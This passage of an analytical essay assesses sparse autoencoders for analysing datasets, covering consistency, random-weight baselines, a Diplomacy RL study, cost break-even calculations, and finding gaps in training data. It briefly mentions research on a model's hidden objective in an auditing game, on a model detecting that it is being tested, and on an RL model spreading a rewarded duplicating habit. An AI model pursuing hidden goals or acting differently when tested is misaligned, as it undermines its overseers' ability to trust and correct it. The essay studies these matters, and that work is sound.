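Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, try to make the dictionaries more consistent. They suspect that part of the problem is the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature values in a single step. Errors in those values then affect how training changes the dictionary. Their method has no encoder and instead repeats three steps:

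1. With the dictionary fixed, an optimisation algorithm searches for the sparse feature values that best reconstruct each activation.
2. The algorithm keeps the active features but recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, to undo the shrinkage.
3. Training updates the dictionary, with a penalty on features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

On artificial data, the new method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs did well when the dictionary was small and its features were about equally common, but did much worse as the dictionary grew or the frequencies became more unequal. Calculating feature values more accurately did not make up for a poor dictionary. For an ordinary SAE with about 3,000 features and a nearly correct dictionary, it raised the correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98. With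 about 12,000 features and a poor dictionary, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

On real vision and language models, the method's dictionaries agreed 17.6% more across seeds than the average for six SAE designs, and its feature values agreed 35.9% more. The advantage over the best of the six must be smaller. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, although in the artificial data the more consistent methods were usually more accurate. The method needs more computation than an ordinary SAE because it solves an optimisation problem for every activation.

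Instability matters less for exploration because findings can be checked without the SAE. If a judge confirms on new texts that embarrassing headlines get more clicks, the finding holds even if another SAE would not have suggested it. But this check can't reveal patterns that the SAE missed, so an analyst shouldn't conclude from one SAE that a pattern is absent.

The alternatives are unstable too. TopicGPT's list of topics changes with the order of the documents, and many clustering algorithms start from random positions. But a trained SAE gives the same feature values every time it processes the same text, so two analysts who use the same public SAE can reproduce each other's counts. This is harder with a language model that proposes new categories on each run.

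### Readable features from random weights

If different training runs produce different features, training may not be what makes the features look meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Gemma and Llama models while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting points. Another let them move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points. The third froze the encoder's random patterns and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

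The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five features; random guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether editing features can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Variation explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
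|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model label some of the features and used the labels to predict which texts would activate them. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the version whose decoder stayed near its random starting values. They conclude that the usual scores can't establish that an SAE has found a model's real features. They present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

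The results are less damaging to SAEs than the main comparison suggests, because no single restricted version matches the trained SAE on everything. A direction that stays "near random" can also still change a good deal during training. If its cosine similarity to its starting point is 0.8, its learned component can be 0.6 times as long as the full direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

Dataset analysis depends mainly on the encoder, which determines the texts that activate each feature. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder could still learn freely, so the random encoder is the more relevant test. The random encoder's features were much harder to label, and predictions were right more than 70% of the time for only about 30% of them. Training therefore helps produce a readable list of candidates. Even so, 30% of a dictionary of 73,728 would be about 22,000 features, which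 is plenty for an analyst to look at.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to describe a model faithfully, because a readable label on a feature is weak evidence that the model uses that concept, and checking the label against documents doesn't make it stronger. An analyst who wants to know what a dataset contains can accept a candidate from any source, even a partly random SAE, as long as it passes a test on the texts. For that analyst, it would be more relevant to compare how many confirmed findings a trained SAE and a partly random one produce from the same data. The closest evidence is the preference study, where the SAE gave more distinct, reliably labelled properties than raw embedding entries did.

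Clustering and language models avoid this problem because their users rarely claim to describe a reader model's internal concepts. A readable name can still mislead an analyst when a cluster's documents have little in common, so clusters need the same check against their documents.

### Do the findings help people?

A hypothesis can be true and readable but still not useful. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests usefulness on records of a Qwen model learning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. To learn how the model's behaviour changed during training, the researchers passed 900 game records through a Gemma reader model with a dictionary of 262,000 features and looked for features whose activity rose or fell over time. Single features were often uninformative, so a language model also combined related ones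 into groups. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the games, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

Three experts rated 54 of the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. The first two columns below show the average share of favourable ratings. The last column shows the share of hypotheses that significantly improved the answers of three language models in an automated test. In that test, the models were given two short excerpts from the games and had to pick the one from later in training.

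| Source | Helpful | Easy to apply | Improved the models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 21% |
| Groups of SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45% |

The experts liked the language model's hypotheses best, but they did worst in the automated test. The test favoured the SAE because each excerpt had only 250 tokens. A feature for royal titles can be active within a sentence, but a plan to betray an ally may take several rounds to become visible. The gap may also be smaller than it appears in the last column. In a comparison of two ways to choose the excerpts, features improved accuracy by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points, and the language model's hypotheses improved it by about 8.

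The researchers then gave the task to 32 volunteers, who judged pairs of excerpts with and without one of 18 hypotheses, for a total of 277 responses. Knowing that the model increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, and knowing that it increasingly played an emperor raised it by 35. But the hypothesis that it switched to foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, although it had helped the language models in the automated test. Several of the volunteers' excerpt pairs contained no foreign language, so the hypothesis could not help with those. Only one of the language model's hypotheses helped, a growing hostility towards Germany, which raised accuracy by 41 points. With about 15 responses per hypothesis, all these figures are very uncertain.

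The usual check doesn't catch this failure. A judge can confirm that a behaviour became more common, but the behaviour may still be too rare or subtle to help someone who reads a few excerpts. The language model's hypotheses had the same problem, and cluster descriptions could too.

In another experiment, the researchers added ten hypotheses from the groups of features to the instructions of a Qwen model that had not trained on the game. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The reported p-value of 0.006 fits twenty games per condition, but the researchers describe ten, and with ten the difference would be borderline significant. They also didn't test advice from the language model's summaries, so it is unclear how much the SAE contributed.

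The most useful finding came from combining the SAE with ordinary reading. The model received a small reward for each message it sent in certain phases, and a feature showed that it had begun sending duplicates. When the researchers read the records, they noticed duplicate diary entries too, which earned nothing. The habit had spread from a rewarded action to a similar, unrewarded one. A second feature and a keyword search confirmed the pattern.

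## What each method costs

The Diplomacy study needed a reader model, a dictionary, a language model to group and label features, and people to read the game records. The table lists the costs of these alongside those of the alternatives, in order of how often an analyst incurs them.

| When the cost arises | SAE | Embedding clustering | Language model that reads the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Train the SAE and label its features, or download both | None with a ready-made embedding model | None |
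| Once per collection of texts | Run every token through the reader model | Embed every document | None |
| For every question | Arithmetic on the features, then relabel and summarise the top ones | Cluster and name the groups | Read the texts again, then summarise |
| For every hypothesis | A judge checks the texts | The same | The same |
| Human time | Set up the reader model, sift the list | Choose the settings, read the groups | Write the prompts, read the proposals |

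The compute needed to train an SAE varies a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports less than an hour on one A40, a mid-range data centre GPU, for an early SAE. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one A100, a more powerful GPU. An SAE for a 70-billion-parameter reader should take far more compute, because the reader first has to process all the training text.

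Testing an SAE's quality also takes compute. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), four common tests take 20 to 40 minutes each on an H100 GPU. Testing 16 SAEs at many points during training took roughly 500 to 650 GPU hours.

Most analysts don't need to train a dictionary, since Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries are free. They still have to run the model that reads the texts. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, which is more than an H100's 80 GB of memory. Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's API instead, which restricted them to texts of under 2,048 tokens. They acknowledge that SAE embeddings take more compute than dense ones, so the argument that SAEs save compute depends on comparing them with language models.

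### Tokens per comparison

Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens that each method used to generate hypotheses in their dataset diffing experiments. The figures are in millions, and the clustering column includes tokens for embedding the differences that Gemini described.

| Experiment | SAE: reader | SAE: Gemini | SAE: total | Gemini, summarising | Gemini, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
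| Three models, each against nine others | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Two system prompts, each against none | 6.3 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The SAE used seven to eight times fewer tokens than its rivals in the first row, and about half as many in the other two. Much of the larger saving in the first row came from reusing the reader's output. The reader processed the replies of all ten models once, and each of the three comparisons then needed only some subtraction and about 0.37 million Gemini tokens to relabel and summarise the top features. In the rival methods, Gemini had to reread all ten replies to every prompt for each new target model. If the reader had also reprocessed the replies for each comparison, the SAE would have used 8.3 million tokens in total, about a third as many as its rivals.

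Rereading the replies three times accounts for only about 7 million of Gemini's 25.3 million tokens. The rest is presumably prompts, instructions and the lists of differences that Gemini wrote and then summarised. A language model method could use fewer tokens by describing each reply once and reusing the descriptions, but a description written before the comparison might leave out what turns out to be distinctive.

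The token counts also leave out three costs: training the SAE, writing the 61,521 labels it came with, and checking the hypotheses.

### When the one-off work pays for itself

Let A be the one-off cost of the dictionary, R the cost of running the texts through the reader, *s* the SAE method's further cost per comparison, and L the language model's cost per comparison. After *n* comparisons on the same texts, the SAE method has cost A + R + *ns* and the language model *nL*. The two are equal when

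n = (A + R) / (L − s)

The first row of the token table gives R = 2.4 million. If the three comparisons in that row each used about the same number of tokens, *s* is roughly 0.37 million and L, for the summarising method, is roughly 8.4 million. With a free, labelled dictionary, A is zero and *n* is 0.3, so the SAE uses fewer tokens from the first comparison.

Now suppose the analyst has a trained SAE but still has to label its features. If each label takes 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, 61,521 labels take about 62 million tokens, and *n* rises to about 8. The guess may be low. In the LLaVA comparison, relabelling up to 200 features and summarising them took 360,000 tokens, or about 1,800 per feature. At that rate, *n* is 14.

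Dataset diffing can start from an unlabelled dictionary, but targeted clustering, retrieval and the search for correlations need most of the dictionary labelled in advance.

The calculation also assumes that every question concerns the same texts. An analyst who compares a new pair of models each time has to pay for the reader again, which changes the formula to *n* = A / (L − s − R). With the figures for LLaVA and Vicuna, the labels would recover their cost only after about 62 comparisons with the summarising method, or about 103 with the clustering method, so somebody who compares two models occasionally has no reason to label a dictionary.

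### The cost of checking

Checking the hypotheses can easily use more tokens than generating them. The ten models' 10,000 replies contain about 2.4 million tokens. A judge that tests ten hypotheses at a time, like the one Kempf and colleagues used, has to read at least that much for each comparison. Testing the ten hypotheses one at a time raises the amount to 24 million. The next table adds these amounts to the totals for the first experiment, in millions of tokens.

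| What the total includes | SAE | Gemini, summarising | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses only | 3.5 | 25.3 | 7.2 |
| Plus a judge testing ten at a time | 10.7 | 32.5 | 3.0 |
| Plus a judge testing one at a time | 75.5 | 97.3 | 1.3 |

Checking adds the same amount to *s* and L, so the break-even point doesn't change, but the saving becomes a much smaller share of the total cost. Kempf and colleagues had the SAE method produce 40 hypotheses instead of ten, and the judge tested hypotheses twice, first on the original replies and then on new ones. An analyst can reduce the cost by checking a random sample of replies, but will be less certain about small differences.

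Kempf and colleagues also consider it essential for a person to verify any hypothesis with important consequences. None of these studies appears to report how many hours its researchers spent reading, though that time may well be the largest cost of a small project.

### From tokens to money

Token prices vary by model, so token counts alone don't show which method is cheaper. In September 2026, the price listing *Gemini 2.5 Flash* gave $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, with half off for batch requests. A rough stand-in for the reader is Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model less than half the size of Llama 3.3 70B. The price list *google ai pricing* puts it at $0.12 per million input tokens. The real cost could be quite different, because an ordinary API returns text rather than activations, so the analyst may have to rent GPUs.

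The next table prices all of Gemini's tokens at the input rate, so its last column matters more than the middle two. That column gives the price per million reader tokens at which the two methods would cost the same.

| Experiment | SAE | Gemini, summarising | Break-even reader price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | $0.62 | $7.59 | $3.03 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | $0.15 | $0.51 | $1.18 |
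| Two system prompts, each against none | $1.09 | $4.62 | $0.68 |

The SAE method compares better on cost than on token count, because the cheaper model does much of its work. Output costs probably widen the gap further. Output costs eight times as much as input, and Gemini writes a list of differences for every prompt in the rival method but only labels and a summary in the SAE method.

Still, the largest saving in the table is $7. Even labelling the whole dictionary at 1,000 tokens per feature would cost only about $18, or $32 if a tenth of the tokens were output. If a researcher spends an afternoon getting a 70-billion-parameter reader to run, that time costs more than many such comparisons would save. For collections of this size, the analyst should therefore choose the method that finds more, not the one that costs less.

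Cost matters for larger collections. With a million replies from each of the ten models, the reader would cost about $290 and the language model method about $7,600. The cost of relabelling would hardly change, since it depends on the number of features selected, not the number of documents. The language model could read only a sample of the replies, but it might miss rare differences.

### Costs when an outcome is recorded

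HypotheSAEs has to train a new SAE for each dataset, so it can't use a free dictionary. But training takes little compute, because the SAE works on one dense embedding per text and has only about a thousand features. Movva and colleagues report these costs for generating 20 hypotheses about the congressional speeches, at OpenAI's January 2025 prices. The HypotheSAEs figures include training on a single workstation GPU.

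| Method | Training excerpts | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 114,000 | 18.1 | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, one unchecked label per feature | 114,000 | 7.9 | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 114,000 | 3.0 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20,000 | 575.4 | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 20,000 | 904.9 | $69.92 |

HypotheSAEs was 32 to 50 times as fast as HypoGeniC and NLParam and cost 9 to 54 times less, although it used nearly six times as much data. The other two methods use a language model to annotate every training text, so their cost grows with the size of the dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that running either one on all 200,000 restaurant reviews would take 78 hours and cost over $500, compared with 20 minutes and about $1 for HypotheSAEs.

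Clustering is the stronger alternative on cost. BERTopic took three minutes and cost 19 cents, and Movva and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for people with limited resources. About nine tenths of the cost of HypotheSAEs comes from comparing three candidate labels for each feature. Without that step, HypotheSAEs costs slightly less than BERTopic, and Movva and colleagues report that it still gives better results.

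Like the token counts for dataset diffing, these figures omit the final check. Testing 20 hypotheses on 12,000 held-out excerpts takes 240,000 judgments. At the same price and the label comparison's rate of about 600 tokens per judgment, this would cost around $23. Including it would bring the total to about $24 for HypotheSAEs, $23 for BERTopic, $34 for HypoGeniC and $93 for NLParam. The methods that rely on a language model would still cost more, but the relative difference for HypoGeniC would no longer be large enough to decide which method to use.

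### Which side gains from falling prices

Language models are getting cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that across five benchmarks, the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

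All of these figures are for a fixed level of performance, which newer models reach at lower cost. The price of a particular model may not fall, and its successor can be more expensive. Google Cloud lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens until the end of 2026 and $1.50 afterwards. Those prices are 2.5 and 5 times the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash. To benefit from the trend, an analyst has to look for a cheaper model that does the job equally well. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the analyst can't use them to tell which cheaper model is as good at finding patterns in texts.

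Language model methods can switch models at once, but a sparse autoencoder method needs a new dictionary whenever its reader model changes. An analyst who keeps Llama 3.3 70B as the reader gains only from cheaper hardware, better software and a cheaper model for the labels.

Suppose the reader's price stayed at $0.12 while the price of Gemini's level of performance fell 13-fold a year. Within a year, the cost of comparing three models with nine others would fall from $7.59 to $0.58 with the language model method, and from $0.62 to $0.31 with the SAE method. The language model method would become cheaper than the SAE method after about 15 months, or about 25 months at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year. Falling prices therefore favour the language model where both methods can answer the question, and make it cheaper to label a new dictionary.

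The SAE keeps its cost advantage when an analyst wants every document scored for every property. For 10,000 replies and 65,536 features, a language model that judged ten properties at a time would need about 66 million calls. At 400 input tokens per call, this would cost about $7,900 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 29 cents for the reader. If the language model's price fell 13-fold, the calls would still cost about $600.

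## What the evidence implies for research priorities

An analyst can try a method on a few thousand texts for a few dollars and drop it if it doesn't work. A research team working to improve SAEs commits people for years, so it needs a broader view of what SAEs are good for. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority.

### DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues call their results on harmful requests disheartening but say they wouldn't have changed course because of those results alone. Other groups had reported failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model, and researchers kept finding new faults in the features themselves. When SAEs did beat a proper baseline, it was usually in a niche or contrived setting. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they clearly helped. Much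 of the field's investment in SAEs had rested on the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability, which the team no longer expected.

It still supported using SAEs to explore mysterious failures in models, and it counted generating hypotheses about labelled texts among the promising results. For future work, it recommended studying why SAEs fail instead of slightly improving their reconstructions. It also suggested that SAEs that need much less compute, or other ways of clustering features, might be good enough. That suggestion suits dataset analysis well, since HypotheSAEs already works with an SAE that takes minutes to train.

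In an exchange about the post, a co-author wrote that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery, and that he leaned towards making discovery a central focus of the field. Another participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and thought it unclear whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor a large upfront investment.

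Smith and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, have since worked on that question. Both supervised the project by Jiang and colleagues, and Nanda also worked on the later comparison by Kempf and colleagues. DeepMind also released a new collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, described in Longterm Wiki's *Gemma Scope 2*.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

At the end of 2025, the team extended its argument to interpretability as a whole. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from reverse-engineering models and towards measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that researchers can't yet test directly. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when these fail. In Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested,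 for example, simple steering worked better than complex methods (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends setting a time limit for open-ended exploration and then validating the result on a proxy task.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, just as Newton and Darwin could not. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises the pragmatic approach, but concedes that slowly pursuing pure understanding is hard to defend when time seems short. The commenter's objection has some force for research into how models work, but less for dataset analysis, where a finding can be useful at once, for example by showing a developer which examples to remove.

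The harder problem for dataset analysis is finding a good proxy task. Testing whether a method can discover patterns requires a known answer, but analysts explore datasets because they don't know the answer. Researchers can plant patterns, as Jiang and colleagues did with Croatian and emojis, but a method that finds planted patterns may not find the ones that matter in real data. Their work on Tulu 3, where they tested a prediction drawn from the training data, suggests a better approach. Researchers could give several methods the same training data and score them on how many of their predictions about the model's behaviour come true. This would not require a complete list of the patterns in the data.

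### What a baseline's win should change

When a simple method does as well as an SAE, a researcher could conclude that SAEs are less valuable than they seemed, or that the task did not require interpretability. Marks argues that the right conclusion depends on whether the simple method uses a model's internals.

He gives an example of each. Linear probes can reveal misleading cues in a dataset, as the sceptics showed with full stops in ChatGPT's texts. Inspecting a probe in this way is arguably interpretability, so the result mostly transfers credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. Marks counts a probe as an ordinary baseline if the researcher uses it only as a classifier. In the second example, an auditing game, researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. This search doesn't require access to the model's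 internals, so Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought.

Most of the alternatives to SAEs in dataset analysis don't examine a model's internals, so when they work well, that is evidence against the need for interpretability in this task. For example, one method has a language model read and compare two sets of replies, and another counts five-word phrases without using a language model at all. When such methods match an SAE, building better SAEs is not the obvious next step.

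In much of this work, however, the SAE doesn't interpret the model under study either. Jiang and colleagues, for example, described Grok's replies with features from Llama. When an SAE wins such a comparison, the result shows that sparse features are useful for analysing text, but provides little evidence that studying Grok's internals would help anyone understand it. Results from dataset analysis should therefore influence how much researchers invest in one text-analysis method over another, but have much less influence on whether they study models' internals.

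Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where people know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For instance, a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. If nearly all the nurses in the training data are women and nearly all the professors are men, a probe trained on that data can't learn to separate gender from profession. A person could still read the labels of the features the classifier uses and remove the features about gender.

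This case doesn't fit neatly into the division between known and unknown concepts, because the concept is known but the usual tools for known concepts lack the examples they need. But the evidence that an SAE has an advantage here is weak. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words worked well on this task, and another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

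### Studying models through their data

Jiang and colleagues want more researchers to study training data and model replies instead of activations, and they see SAEs as a good tool for this. Interpretability researchers have mostly studied activations, even though training data strongly shapes what a model does and its replies are what affect users.

Peng and colleagues suggest applying the same tool well beyond language models, to find how models stereotype groups of people, which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare, and what information from court hearings affects judges' bail decisions. In many fields, a model that uses all the available text predicts an outcome better than one restricted to the factors that experts have named. This gap suggests that the experts' theories are incomplete, and readable features could help identify the missing factors. They could also show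 that the better predictions rest on something illegitimate, such as a detail recorded only after the outcome was known.

These proposals claim that researchers should study models through their data and that they should use sparse features to do it. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. OpenAI's search for goblins, Anthropic's discovery of coordinated accounts and the auditing game all support it, and none of them required sparse features.

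A reasonable middle view is that the question should determine the method. A team that wants to know what a model will learn from its fine-tuning data should start with counts, clusters and a language model, and add an SAE when those methods miss something or can't cover enough of the data. This approach applies the DeepMind team's advice on simple methods to datasets. It also suggests that SAE researchers should look for questions that simpler tools handle badly, which may include what a dataset doesn't contain.

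### What a training set lacks

Sparse autoencoders can help developers look for situations a model never saw in training. If an autoencoder is trained on broader data than the model's training set, the features that never activate on the training set are candidates for what is missing. Clustering the training set can't find these gaps because it only groups texts that are already there.

Most of those candidates are irrelevant, just as a feature about military ranks is irrelevant to a set of cooking questions. The analyst therefore also needs a reference set that resembles the inputs the model will receive, to look for features that are active on the reference texts but not on the training texts.

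With a reference set, an analyst can also find gaps by clustering it together with the training set and looking for clusters that contain only reference texts. The dictionary may have an advantage because it makes finer distinctions and can assign many properties to one text. For example, a training set might include medical questions and questions from angry users but no angry medical questions. Neither topic clusters nor a list of single features would reveal that gap, but an analyst could look for pairs of features that never occur together.

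Some gaps are also due to chance. If a feature is active on one in 1,000 reference texts, a training set of 1,000 similar texts has a 37% chance of containing no example. With 10,000 texts, the chance is less than one in 20,000. A feature can also be inactive because of a fault in the dictionary, for example if more specific features have absorbed its concept. Searching the training set for the labelled property is a quick check, since a few clear examples would show that the property isn't missing.

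### Selecting examples for coverage

In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to choose a varied subset of a large training set. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Their greedy method goes through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeps each one that activates a feature not yet covered. A second method skips examples whose features overlap too much with those of examples already selected.

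The most relevant alternative is #InsTag, in which a language model tags each instruction with the user's intentions and a program then selects examples that add new tags. The developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 used it. Yang and colleagues tested #InsTag alongside a filter based on dense embeddings and a rule that takes the longest instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on each selection and measured how many verifiable instructions it followed, such as using a keyword at least three times. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed under the more lenient of two scoring rules.

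| Examples selected | #InsTag | Dense embeddings | Longest instructions | SAE, greedy | SAE, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 30.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 | 44.9 | 37.4 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 42.9 |
| Alpaca, 5,000 | – | 37.9 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 43.7 |
| WizardLM, 1,000 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| WizardLM, 3,000 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 45.1 | 51.0 | 44.2 |
| WizardLM, 5,000 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 48.2 | 48.4 |

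An SAE method leads in every row, but which one varies, and an analyst wouldn't know in advance which to pick. The 44.9 in the first row is also doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 37.5 for what seems to be the same selection.

The longest instructions are the most informative baseline because both SAE methods also consider long instructions first, so this comparison comes closest to isolating what the features add. In two of the six rows, the better SAE method beats this baseline by less than one point. Length is also a problem for measuring coverage in general. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and the number of features active on it, so a collection of long texts will appear to have fewer gaps than a collection of short ones.

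AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare replies with those of a strong reference model. With 5,000 WizardLM examples, the greedy method's win rate on this test, corrected for reply length, was 22.8%, compared with 9.6% for the dense embeddings and 6.1% for #InsTag. The comparison did not include the method of choosing the longest instructions.

#InsTag has no result for 5,000 Alpaca examples because it ran out of examples with new tags. This might suggest that tags are too coarse, but the greedy SAE method avoids the problem partly by starting again with an empty list of covered features, which a method based on tags could also do.

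### Writing the missing examples

Selection can't add what the full dataset lacks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use missing features to decide which new examples to write:

1. A language model labels the features of an SAE and decides which are relevant to the task.
2. A program lists the relevant features that are active on at least one reference text but on none of the starting data.
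3. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from its label. The SAE identifies one that activates the feature strongly and one that does so weakly.
4. The language model writes more texts with this pair as a guide, and the program keeps those that activate the feature.

For detecting toxic requests, the reference set was 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, and the method found 214 missing features, including one about robbery and burglary and another about cheating in exams. The new texts produced some activation in 82% of the missing features, but a clearly positive activation in only 46%.

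Li and colleagues then compared the resulting training data with data from seven other synthesis methods, using the same number of new examples for each. They scored toxicity detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score about 7. They scored reward modelling by accuracy in predicting which reply people prefer, and instruction following by the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

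| Training data | Toxicity detection | Reward modelling | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 62.9 | 1.8 |
| Best rival method | 58.8 | 72.8 | 11.3 |
| Missing features | 62.6 | 76.2 | 20.3 |

The lead in instruction following is large and took only 2,000 synthetic examples. The lead in toxicity detection is less certain because it is about the size of the standard deviation between runs. Gains on mathematics and coding were small, at most 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suspect that features from a single layer don't capture complex reasoning well.

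These comparisons don't show whether the gain comes from using SAE features or from targeting gaps in the data. An ablation on toxicity detection tests this. Filling underrepresented clusters of dense embeddings gave a score of 45.6, writing texts for random SAE features gave 50.6, and writing them for the missing features gave 62.6. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that using sparse features helps and that choosing the missing ones helps further.

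However, the three figures may not all come from the same kind of training. The 62.6 comes from fine-tuning the language model itself. By default, the paper's ablations train only a classifier on top of the model, and the missing features scored 49.1 in that setting. If the other two figures come from the default setting, random features did at least as well as missing ones. Several other ablations evidently fine-tune the model without being labeled that way, so the other two figures may also come from fine-tuning, but a conclusion this important needs a clearer test.

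Two other experiments are more reassuring. With the default setting throughout, the score rose from 45.6 to 49.1 as coverage of the missing features increased from 30% to 100%. The score also rose with coverage when the researchers kept the number of examples at 200, so the gain didn't come only from having more data. When they gave 20% of the features the labels of other features, coverage fell from 82% to 71% and the score from 62.6 to 58.9, which suggests that the labels helped.

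The features also worked across models. Qwen2 7B improved 1.6 to 5.1 points more with data based on Llama's features than with data based on its own. So a developer may be able to look for gaps with another model's public dictionary, even if the model being trained has none.

### A checklist instead of a dictionary

A language model could also list what the training data ought to contain, and a judge could check which items are missing. For toxic requests, any capable model would list robbery, drug dealing and cheating in exams, which are among Li and colleagues' examples of relevant features, so these are effectively known concepts. The checklist would come with readable definitions, wouldn't need a dictionary, and could include items that a reference set lacks.

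Checking 8,637 texts against 214 items, with ten items per call, would take about 190,000 calls and cost about $23 at the rate used in the earlier estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It would cost less if the judge stopped looking for an item after finding a few examples.

The dictionary should do better where the gap is hard to think of. A language model asked to list kinds of toxic request will probably list subjects before ways of asking, such as hiding a request in the middle of a long story. If the model that writes the checklist also wrote much of the training data, the checklist may omit the same things the data does. Features derived from real users' texts don't depend on what a language model happens to list. But a language model could also read the reference texts and add to its checklist as it goes, much as TopicGPT builds its list of topics, which would remove some of the dictionary's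 advantage.

Neither paper's main comparison includes such a checklist. #InsTag comes closest, but its tags describe the examples in the dataset rather than the ones that should be there. For a fair test, researchers could remove several kinds of example from a training set, some obvious and some subtle, and give each method the same reference texts. They would count how many of the removed kinds each method identified in its first 50 suggestions. They could then write the same number of new examples for each method's suggestions and compare the models trained on them.
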